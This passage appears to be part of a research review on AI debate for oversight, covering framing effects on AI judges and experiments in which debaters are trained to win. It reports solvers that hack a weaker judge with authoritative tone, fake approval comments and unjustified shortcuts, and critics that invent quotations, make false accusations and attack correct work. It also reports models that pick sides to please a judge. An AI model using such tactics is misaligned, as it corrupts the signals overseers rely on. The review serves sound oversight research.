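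The effect of the number of arguments varied by judge. Eight judges showed a significant preference, five for the advocate who made more points and three for the one who made fewer. All four Qwen set-ups favored more points, and both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups favored fewer. So extra claims, which helped AI persuaders in conversation with people, don't help with every AI judge. A debater could still learn whether its own judge favors more points or fewer.

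Finally, Suttle and Lillis classified the arguments by type. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of a law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. The judges may prefer textual arguments, or advocates may appeal to purpose when the text doesn't support their side.

None of these tests varies the prose while holding the legal points fixed. Rewriting GPT-5.1's points in GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o's points in GPT-5.1's style, would come much closer to doing that. Even then, these cases have no right answers, so a larger effect of content wouldn't show that the judges reached better decisions.

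### Hardship stories and credit scores

Other researchers have varied how a single case is presented, without opposing advocates, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) reports that emotional stories have almost no effect on AI models when the models apply a rule.

In one scenario, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right decision is to refuse. One version adds a distressing account of the applicant's housing problems. Another adds a neutral passage of similar length, such as a description of a botanical garden. In a third, the applicant's score is 700, so the right decision is to approve. A good judge should respond only to the change in the score.

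Chun and Elkins tested eight models on nine scenarios from healthcare, finance and education. The effect of the emotional story, measured by Cohen's h (a standard measure of the gap between two proportions), was 0.003. Near an approval rate of 50 per cent, that is about 0.15 percentage points. When the evidence changed, the models responded correctly in 82 per cent of cases, so they weren't just repeating one decision.

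The emotional material still had a negligible effect when the researchers removed the instructions describing it as inadmissible, so those instructions don't explain why it had so little influence on the models. When the researchers placed the story among the facts of the case instead of in a separate section, approvals rose by 2.3 points, which could be chance. In five additional immigration cases, the story had a small but detectable effect of 0.8 points.

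Chun and Elkins's comparison with people is less well supported. They say the effect is about a hundred times smaller than in humans, citing human values of h between 0.3 and 0.8. Those values come from other tasks, including the jury experiments on inadmissible evidence. Such evidence is often relevant to the case, whereas Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to contain nothing relevant. A fair comparison would give people the same credit score, rule and story as the models.

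Chun and Elkins limit their conclusion to decisions with explicit rules. Seven of their eight models reversed decisions when the researchers inserted a direct instruction to do so. Resistance to emotion therefore didn't make the models resistant to manipulation in general.

### Values, deadlines and leading questions

In the benchmark by Hwang and colleagues, value-laden descriptions changed 36 to 47 per cent of decisions. On the benchmark's US Supreme Court cases alone, they changed 40 to 49 per cent, compared with roughly 19 to 25 per cent for neutral paraphrases. The researchers had deliberately slanted each description towards the option that the model had originally rejected.

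They also tested the effect of time by describing the rejected option in terms of its immediate consequences and the chosen one in terms of its long-term consequences. Across all subjects, this changed 23 to 38 per cent of decisions, compared with 16 to 23 per cent for paraphrases. The effect was strongest in medical emergencies.

Hwang and colleagues say that their descriptions preserve the facts, and the descriptions scored high on automatic checks for this, but some examples are doubtful. In one, a social media post with "harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that opens a debate, so the second description leaves out that the post is harmful. Similarly, it can be reasonable to choose a treatment based on whether it helps today or in several months. Part of the measured sensitivity may therefore be a sensible response to different content.

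In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) kept each situation the same and changed only the question about it. They built 54,756 questions from 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one legal situation, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and doesn't know which office to name. The correct category is court procedure, but a question can suggest another answer by asking whether this is a consumer matter. Some questions also mention a detail that points towards the right or wrong category.

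Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions on law, finance and medicine. They got 55 to 62 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right when the wording was neutral. Accuracy rose to between 70 and 90 per cent when the wording favoured the right option, and generally fell, to between 48 and 62 per cent, when it favoured a wrong one.

Larger models were less swayed by the suggestion. When the question only named an option, Llama 3.1 8B was right 84 per cent of the time if that option was correct and 34 per cent if it was wrong, a gap of 50 points. The 70B version scored 67 and 61 per cent, a gap of 6 points. The smaller model's 84 per cent depended largely on its tendency to pick whichever option the question named.

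Kim and colleagues' most dramatic result, that no model correctly answered every yes-or-no version of even one situation, is harder to interpret. Each situation had about 63 versions, half of them negative questions such as whether something is "not" a consumer matter, "correct?" A model that was right 95 per cent of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all 63 right in only 4 per cent of situations. The models also had to answer in a few words, with no room to reason. The score of zero shows that they were inconsistent, but it exaggerates how often framing changed individual answers.

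### Why the benchmarks disagree

| Study | Task | Models | Change in presentation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins | Apply an explicit rule | Eight instruction-trained models | An emotional story with no bearing on the rule | Approval rate almost unchanged |
| Hwang and colleagues | Choose between two options in a dilemma | Mainly three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Descriptions that appeal to particular values | 36–47% of decisions changed, against 18–22% for paraphrase |
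| Kim and colleagues | Classify a situation or choose a diagnosis | Nine open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters | A question that favours the right or a wrong option | 70–90% accuracy against 48–62% |

The biggest difference is probably the task. A credit score of 672 is below 680 however sad the applicant's story is, so the model can ignore everything else. A dilemma between free expression and protection from harm has no such threshold, and a description that emphasises one value gives the model a reason to choose it. Legal and medical categories fall in between, since they have right answers but require judgement about which details matter.

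The studies also use different manipulations, but their results partly agree. In Hwang and colleagues' benchmark, the manipulation closest to an emotional story is more vivid wording, which had no more effect than paraphrase. Models may be fairly resistant to vivid or emotional language but sensitive to suggestions about which consideration matters or which answer is expected. The large effects come from what political communication research calls emphasis framing, where framing and content are hardest to separate.

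Model size also explains some of the conflict. Kim and colleagues' results improved with size, although Hwang and colleagues report that their patterns persisted in larger and commercial models. The measures also differ. Chun and Elkins's effect size compares overall approval rates, so a switch from refusal to approval cancels a switch the other way. Hwang and colleagues count every switch, including those that would have happened by chance.

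Most debates combine both types of task. An AI judge can read a log to find out whether the shop's database had any free connections at 16:10, and an emotional account of lost sales is unlikely to change its answer. To decide whether the update or the surge better explains the failure, the judge must weigh several facts, which leaves room for a debater to suggest which ones matter. None of these three benchmarks includes an opponent who could object to such a suggestion.

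### Debaters facing a judge with a known outlook

A debater could also adapt its position to the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 questions with no established right answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's opinion, and asked which side it wanted to argue.

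The models often switched to the side that the judge described to them would be expected to favour, but they rarely abandoned their own opinion when they had no description. This shows that models will choose a position to please a judge even without training to win debates. It doesn't show that the tactic works, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and wasn't assigned an outlook.

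When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of its 290 debates in every pairing of models but one. It could answer the argument its opponent had just made, and it had the last word, which is also an advantage in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates. But the human judges of the unslanted detective stories chose the first speaker 71 per cent of the time.

Carro and colleagues compared debates in which a model argued for its own opinion with debates in which it argued against that opinion. All four models won more often when they argued for their own opinion. This seems to support the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Carro and colleagues argue.

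Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what their authors believed, it preferred the ones their authors disagreed with. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a false position requires more elaborate arguments, which may look better to a reader.

A simpler explanation is that the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85 per cent of debates, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters usually favoured that side too, they would win more often when they defended it, even with worse arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably had a substantial effect. Testing the premise about lying would require a judge that had no opinion or disagreed with the debaters.

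### When debate helps a model judge

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested whether competing arguments make an AI judge more accurate. They had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones in mathematics, programming, logic and problems involving images. Earlier gains had come mostly from debates about a text hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on tasks where the judge could see everything. According to Carro and colleagues' later review, judges weren't consistently more accurate with debate than when they simply answered the question themselves. Kenton and colleagues also introduced a version of debate in which one debater chooses its side and the other has to oppose it.

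Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions in which debate does help when nothing is hidden. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Neither debater had to defend a falsehood. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

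They tried five pairs of strong and weak models and scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In those three pairs, most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them and rejected right solutions about as often as before.

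In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after reading the critic's argument. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the solution in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when there was only a proposer, and in 31 per cent when there was also a critic. Otherwise, it tended to report that the two sides disagreed and pick one.

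This suggests how debate could make slant more effective. A judge that only compares two accounts has to rely mainly on their content and presentation, whereas one that tests a program on the critic's example can also rely on the result. Elasky and colleagues didn't vary the presentation, so they have no direct evidence of this. Both conditions failed together in the same two pairs, so it's impossible to say which mattered more. With only five pairs, both conditions could also be signs of some other difference between the models.

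Later rounds rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. One good objection was enough, at least when the judge could check it. Anyone who wants a single verdict could therefore skip the later rounds, but this is weak evidence about whether replies can correct slant. The critics had no reward for winning and were free to agree, so there may have been little slant to correct.

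The judges in the successful pairs also scored within three points of the critic, so their accuracy depended heavily on how good and how honest the critic was. A critic that is rewarded whenever the judge sides with it has an incentive to object to correct solutions too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists making judges harder to exploit as future work.

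## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Most of the debaters in the experiments so far argued persuasively because someone instructed them to. Training a debater to win reinforces whatever wins debates. If a confident tone beats a plain one in 52 debates out of 100, the model gradually learns to sound confident, even if nobody asked it to slant its arguments.

Training debaters to win can also make them more accurate, since correct answers should win more often than wrong ones. Whether a model learns to be more accurate or to slant its framing depends on which earns more reward and which is easier to learn.

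Khan and colleagues imitated training by choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, but that method can only select tactics the model already uses. A tactic that appears in one draft out of 10,000 would turn up in about one in 600 sets of 16 drafts. Reinforcement learning can start from a mild version of the tactic and strengthen it over many steps, until the model uses it every time.

### The first trained debaters

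In an early design from Anthropic (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan planned to train debaters against copies of themselves. The judge would also learn from debates on questions whose answers the researchers knew. The researchers hoped that judge and debaters would settle on ways of arguing that led to accurate verdicts.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. They measured a debater's skill by how often it beat versions of itself saved at other points in training. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more skilled.

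In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers said that debate was the only method they tried in which a stronger AI made the judge significantly more accurate. They also trained the judge to be calibrated, because the AI judge in an earlier comparison had believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model without an opponent, can make wrong answers more convincing.

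Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, half of which were wrong, so their experiment could show whether a judge chose better between two given answers, but not whether training led a model to give better answers. That last question matters most to a developer who plans to use the trained model without a debate.

### A stronger model and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026 by Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests that second effect. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge was not updated during training. It could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself, and the model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

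In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The same model learned both roles. The researchers never assigned the solver a wrong answer, and they used the correct answers only for measurement.

For each solution, the judge gave eight independent verdicts. The solver's reward was the share that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. Averaging the verdicts can't remove errors the judge makes consistently. The critic also gets the same reward for getting a correct solution rejected as for exposing a wrong one.

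Kenton and colleagues detected judge hacking by tracking how closely the verdicts matched the truth. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts reveal nothing. If TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN the number of correct solutions it rejects, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts and TN the number of wrong solutions it rejects, then:

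MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An invented example shows why they needed it. Suppose the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns in between to make its solutions look better.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
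| Late in training | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

The reward has gone up by more than a third while the solver's accuracy hasn't changed. A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

### Where the 45 per cent comes from

Similarly, in the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

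For comparison, the researchers trained a solver with rewards from a program that checked its final answers. Its results give a rough ceiling on what any judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The share of the gap that debate closed is its gain over the baseline divided by the checker's gain over the baseline:

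(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The percentage is a ratio of two small differences, and it sounds more impressive than the underlying 2.1 points. The answer checker's figure comes from a single training run, and its 95 per cent interval extends down to 75.9 per cent. If the true ceiling were 75.9 per cent, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

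They consider the stability more important than the higher peak. To stop training the baseline at its peak of 72.6 per cent, a developer would have to know when accuracy was highest, which requires the correct answers. Without them, the developer would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model, so comparing the peaks makes the baseline look better than it would probably be in practice.

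Slower learning could have delayed hacking in the debate condition, even without a critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline trained equally slowly would have been a useful comparison. Slower learning alone seems less likely to explain the higher peak.

### What the solver and the critic learned

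Without a critic, the solver learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also began adding comments that imitated a judge or critic approving of its work. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

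One late solution was to a problem about a secretary who types whichever letter is on top of a pile. The task was to count the possible orders in which the letters remaining after lunch might be typed. The solver assumed that the last letter would always come next, and got 128 instead of 704. It then filled much of the page with imagined approval and assurances that it was right. The judge repeated the argument in its own words and accepted it.

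These behaviours didn't develop in the same way when the solver had a critic, although the solver still used shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic mainly learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge, and to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. The complaints about ambiguity sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

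By default, the researchers instructed the critic to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack from the start. Instructions made the summaries in Giannouris and colleagues' experiment less slanted, but in these runs the reward favoured objecting to everything, and this outweighed an explicit instruction to be honest.

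Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic using the correct answers. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, which suggests that an honest debater can know the right answer and still struggle to convince the judge. They suspect that its verdicts were too noisy, or too hard to change, for the critic to learn what would persuade the judge.

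Judge hacking also carried over easily from one problem to another. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the baseline solver's reward rose faster, and its ways of exploiting the judge still worked on new problems better than its mathematics did. They suggest that a weakness in the judge may be much the same whatever the question, while each type of problem needs its own mathematical skill. This is a particular concern for framing because an authoritative tone can go with any answer, so a debater that learns that it works on one subject can use it on all the others.

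### The price of a word limit

All the debate results above depend on a limit on how much the critic can write. In preliminary runs without that limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer, though no one had told it to write more. It soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer arguments.

A critic that always wins also stops the solver from learning. Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones. A correct solution then earns 0.6 more reward on average than a wrong one, which gives the solver a strong training signal. If the critic wins so often that the judge accepts only 3 per cent of correct solutions and 1 per cent of wrong ones, the difference falls to 0.02, and random variation in the verdicts can easily hide it.

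Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward from critiques that exceeded them. All three limits kept the game balanced and gave similar peak accuracy. But the limits restrict useful content as well as padding, and even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error to the judge.

It also doesn't prevent other kinds of framing. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

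Other ways of helping the judge did worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than the baseline. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance then fell quickly. Plain, orderly presentation seems here to have taken effort away from the mathematics without making the judge harder to fool.

### When the judge is weaker still

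The researchers next weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and added capitals and bold type.

When the solver could reply to the critique, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed closer to the truth than with a critique alone, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the standard judge and one critique. The extra turn did not help the standard judge in preliminary runs, presumably because it already judged well enough without it.

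The solver used its reply partly to correct the critic and partly to copy the critic's style, with capitals, bold type and accusations. This is roughly what the simple game based on the detective experiment predicts, with both sides adopting a tactic because it benefits them. Accuracy held up anyway, but Kenton and colleagues say these aren't the behaviours they had hoped for.

Only some of what the models learned counts as slant. Length, emphasis and an authoritative tone are framing, but an invented quotation is a lie, and a solver that pretends to be the judge is using a third kind of tactic. The training runs measure all kinds of judge hacking together, so they don't show how much would remain if debaters could say only true things.

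### A run in which the critic fooled the judge

Another 2026 experiment seems to point the other way. Wells and colleagues also trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became less accurate because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In a version with four turns, it learned another tactic that didn't need a real error. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

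Accuracy could still rise because the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, not from the reward's overall level. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, most correct solutions go unrewarded, but they are still three times as likely to be rewarded as wrong ones. The same reasoning applies to the long-winded critic, except that here the difference remained large enough for the solver to learn from.

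| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough that the model had a lot to learn | Easier problems that the model had largely mastered |
| Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Maximum length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or about 550 words |
| Effect on the solver | Accuracy rose and stayed high | Accuracy rose |
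| Effect on the judge | Verdicts stayed about as accurate | Judge rejected more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first row. They think Wells and colleagues had to handicap the Qwen model by limiting how long it could reason, because it could already solve most of the problems. When a solver is nearly always right, an honest critic also has few errors to find, so the critic can earn more reward only by attacking correct work.

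The length of the critiques may matter just as much. Wells and colleagues allowed several times as many words as the Google DeepMind team did, and the DeepMind critic also dominated the game when its critiques had no length limit. The weakened judge fell for bluffs much as the Llama judge fell for harsh language. The two experiments conflict less than their headline results do, since both produced a more accurate solver and a critic willing to mislead. They differ mainly in how well the judge resisted that critic. Wells and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of the difference could also be chance.

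### Whether the critic has to be trained

If training teaches critics to mislead, a developer might prefer to train only the solver. Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to every critique. They calculated what would happen if the solver and the critic each chose the best of several attempts.

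If J(a, c) is the judge's confidence in solution a after reading critique c, the solver should choose the solution with the highest value of

min J(a, c), taken over the available critiques c.

Suppose a polished wrong solution scores 0.9 when the judge reads it alone, but 0.2 after the best objection. A plainer correct solution scores 0.7 alone and 0.6 after the best objection. The solver would choose the polished solution if there were no critic, but the plainer one if there were.

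The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the tasks were programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On programming and proofs, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this effect. Letting the solver reply then improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

Choosing the critique that most lowered the judge's confidence, instead of an ordinary one, made almost no difference overall. It helped on some programming problems because the strongest critiques contained an input on which the program failed. In one case, a weak critique left the judge 59 per cent confident in a wrong program, and a strong one with a worked counterexample reduced that to zero. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no counterexample, and selecting among them made the result worse. Selection seems to help when the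 chosen critique contains evidence the judge can use, but when there is no such evidence to find, it can only favour critiques that sway the judge in some other way.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic. Both results may be right, because a solver that picks from 20 attempts has little opportunity to discover what an unchanging critic misses, while one that trains for thousands of steps has plenty. Gould and colleagues say their method can't detect habits that spread from one question to another, and that stronger pressure on the solver might make a better critic worthwhile. Their main analysis also used only 28 questions.

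### Whether the verdicts make good rewards

Before training, a developer can check whether a judge's verdicts would reward correct solutions, as Elasky and colleagues did for programming and logic. They argue that accepting a wrong solution harms training more than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward.

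Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores as percentages.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's further arguments | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
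| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In all three pairs, the judge did 7 to 11 points worse when the solution's author kept arguing for it. Nobody had trained these models to win or told them to defend a wrong answer. They were, in effect, defending answers they believed, and the further advocacy made the judges too willing to agree. Debate compares well with this continued advocacy, but a critique clearly improved on reading the solution alone only in the first pair.

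The judges also relied heavily on the critic. For the first pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The other two pairs showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Critics make mistakes on harder problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think their judges often just approved whatever the critic concluded.

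A reader objected that Elasky and colleagues' setup isn't adversarial debate, since the critic may agree with the solution, and that it amounts to a grader with some extra help. They accept that their version is collaborative, and plan to train models in both collaborative and adversarial games. Their results therefore show what a cooperative critic can add to a reward, but not how much of that benefit would remain if the critic were rewarded for winning.

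### What mathematics leaves out

Researchers can detect judge hacking in mathematics because they can compare every verdict with the correct answer. Nobody has that answer for most of the questions that debate is meant for, and on those questions the rising reward in Kenton and colleagues' baseline would have looked like success.

But mathematics also gives honest debaters an advantage. The judge can repeat a calculation and ignore the tone of the presentation, and this judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help. The solver could earn more reward by getting better at mathematics. In one test, the researchers instructed it to give convincing wrong answers, and training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. They think it stopped following the instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win. If the judge can't recognise a correct answer,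 or the model can't easily find one, persuasion may be easier to learn.

The task was harder than it needed to be because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. Finding a faulty step didn't settle the answer, so the judge might still have to work it out for itself. Debate might do better when exposing one faulty step is enough to decide the case.

The larger gap concerns emphasis. A mathematical solution doesn't depend on which true facts its author chose to mention, and leaving out a necessary step is an error. An explanation of why the payment page failed always leaves something out, so a critic can truthfully complain that the engineer's restart got too little attention, or that the traffic figures deserved more. When the mathematical critic raised such quibbles, it seldom won a majority, because the judge could work through the problem and see that the answer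 still stood, but the shop's manager can't calculate how much weight a neglected fact should carry.

These runs are therefore good evidence that an opponent can restrain judge hacking when the judge can check the objections. They provide much less evidence about disputes in which every objection is true and the only question is how much it matters. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, and they suggest studying such tasks in future work.

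## Changes to the protocol that could limit framing

Word limits stopped trained critics from winning by length alone, but a debater with 150 words can still choose its facts, their order and its tone. Developers could also change what the judge reads, how the debaters respond to each other, or how the judge reaches a verdict. Researchers have tested few of these changes against slant in a debate, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

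### Removing style before the judge reads

The judge could start with a plain list of facts that both debaters accept, like the six numbered facts about the payment page. Words such as "just" and "collapsed" would disappear, and neither side could gain by writing more. But the debaters have to agree on the list, and if either can veto an entry, the one blaming the surge will strike out the two earlier busy days. If either can instead add any true entry, the list may grow to thousands of log lines, and the manager will again depend on the debaters to point out the important ones.

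In a neutral restatement, a third AI model rewrites both cases in the same plain style and at the same length. This removes differences in tone and length, but it doesn't correct for selection, because the restater works from the facts the debaters chose. If neither debater mentions the busy days, the restatement omits them too. A restater with access to the logs could add them, but it would then be deciding which facts matter, with no opponent to challenge its choices.

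A restater can also introduce slant by accident. If it shortens "the page failed 130 minutes after the update" to "the page failed after the update", it hides the delay and helps the side blaming the update. Debaters in training would learn which phrasings still favour them after rewriting. Each debater could check the restatement of its own case, but that would give both another chance to argue about wording.

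There seems to be no published test of neutral restatement in a debate. The nearest evidence is from AI judges marking real students' mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 answers that the judge had mismarked by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the logic. The judge still misjudged 64 of them badly and gave only two the exact mark. Style was therefore not the main problem. But the students weren't trying to mislead anyone, so restatement might do more against deliberate slant.

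Khan and colleagues' quotation-only test gives more reason for hope, since removing the debaters' prose made their AI judge more accurate.

### Naming slant and asking questions

In the detective experiment, the opponent never saw the slanted text. An opponent who saw it could point out that "just 130 minutes" and "more than two hours" describe the same interval. A protocol could make such objections easier to judge by requiring the objector to offer a plainer phrase. The other debater would then have to accept it or name a fact it leaves out. The debater would have to accept deleting "just", which removes no facts, but could reject changing "equally heavy traffic" to "heavy traffic" because that removes a comparison that matters.

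This rule is untested, and debaters could abuse it. Google DeepMind's trained critics learned to make unfounded accusations, and failed objections in court made the disputed evidence more influential. Arguing about wording also leaves less room for evidence. A separate AI model could flag slanted claims instead, but its false alarms would penalise honest emphasis, and a judge might treat unflagged claims as approved.

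Cross-examination can also expose omissions. A debater who has left out the busy days has to respond when asked whether traffic had ever been this heavy. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) simulated this kind of questioning by having one AI model defend an answer while a weaker one challenged it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenger, accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1 per cent). It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model, but that increase could be due to chance.

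Questioning worked much less well on harder material. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, Sonnet gave its own answers, and Haiku accepted 32 per cent of the wrong ones and only 25 per cent of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. The shop's manager, who can't read the logs, might likewise not think to ask about earlier traffic, but in a debate the opponent could suggest the question.

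### Letting the two sides agree

Debaters use slant because it helps them win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that incentive by asking two AI consultants to find the right answer together. The consultants start with different answers, reached independently. On each turn, they look for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge reads the exchange and decides.

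The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one consultant had started with the right answer. These are averages across two pairs of consultants, three sets of questions and two weak judges:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Consultants advise the judge separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always using the more accurate consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

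Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random, and disagreement resolution beat it in 10 of the 12 combinations. But on average, collaboration did no better than trusting the stronger consultant from the start. It did better with one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, at 67.6 per cent against 64.9.

The judge had little to decide. The consultants agreed at least 96 per cent of the time, and in a count using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. Accuracy is then roughly:

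accuracy ≈ P(consultants agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × P(judge picks the right side)

For example, suppose the consultants agree on the right answer in 61 per cent of cases, agree on a wrong one in 36 per cent and disagree in the remaining 3 per cent. A judge who settled the disagreements by tossing a coin would be right 62.5 per cent of the time, and one who settled them perfectly would be right 64 per cent of the time. Because the judge settles so few cases, its weakness for slant has little effect on accuracy, but so does its ability to catch mistakes. Jiang and colleagues call it an *agreement trap* when the consultants accept the same wrong answer.

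Presentation may still influence the consultants themselves. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86 per cent of its recorded moves, and 36 per cent of its moves were from the right answer to the wrong one. The experiment doesn't show whether evidence or wording persuaded it.

The method also assumes honest consultants, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test it in training. Rewarding consultants for agreeing would encourage them to agree even on wrong answers, and rewarding them for being right requires known answers. In their tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups.

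### Reading both orders and scoring the evidence

A judge's preference for the first or last argument is easier to correct than most effects of framing, because the judge's estimates from both orders can be averaged. Suppose an AI judge puts the chance that the update was to blame at 80 per cent when it reads the argument for that claim first, and at 50 per cent when it reads it second. The average is 65 per cent, and the order shifted each estimate 15 points from it.

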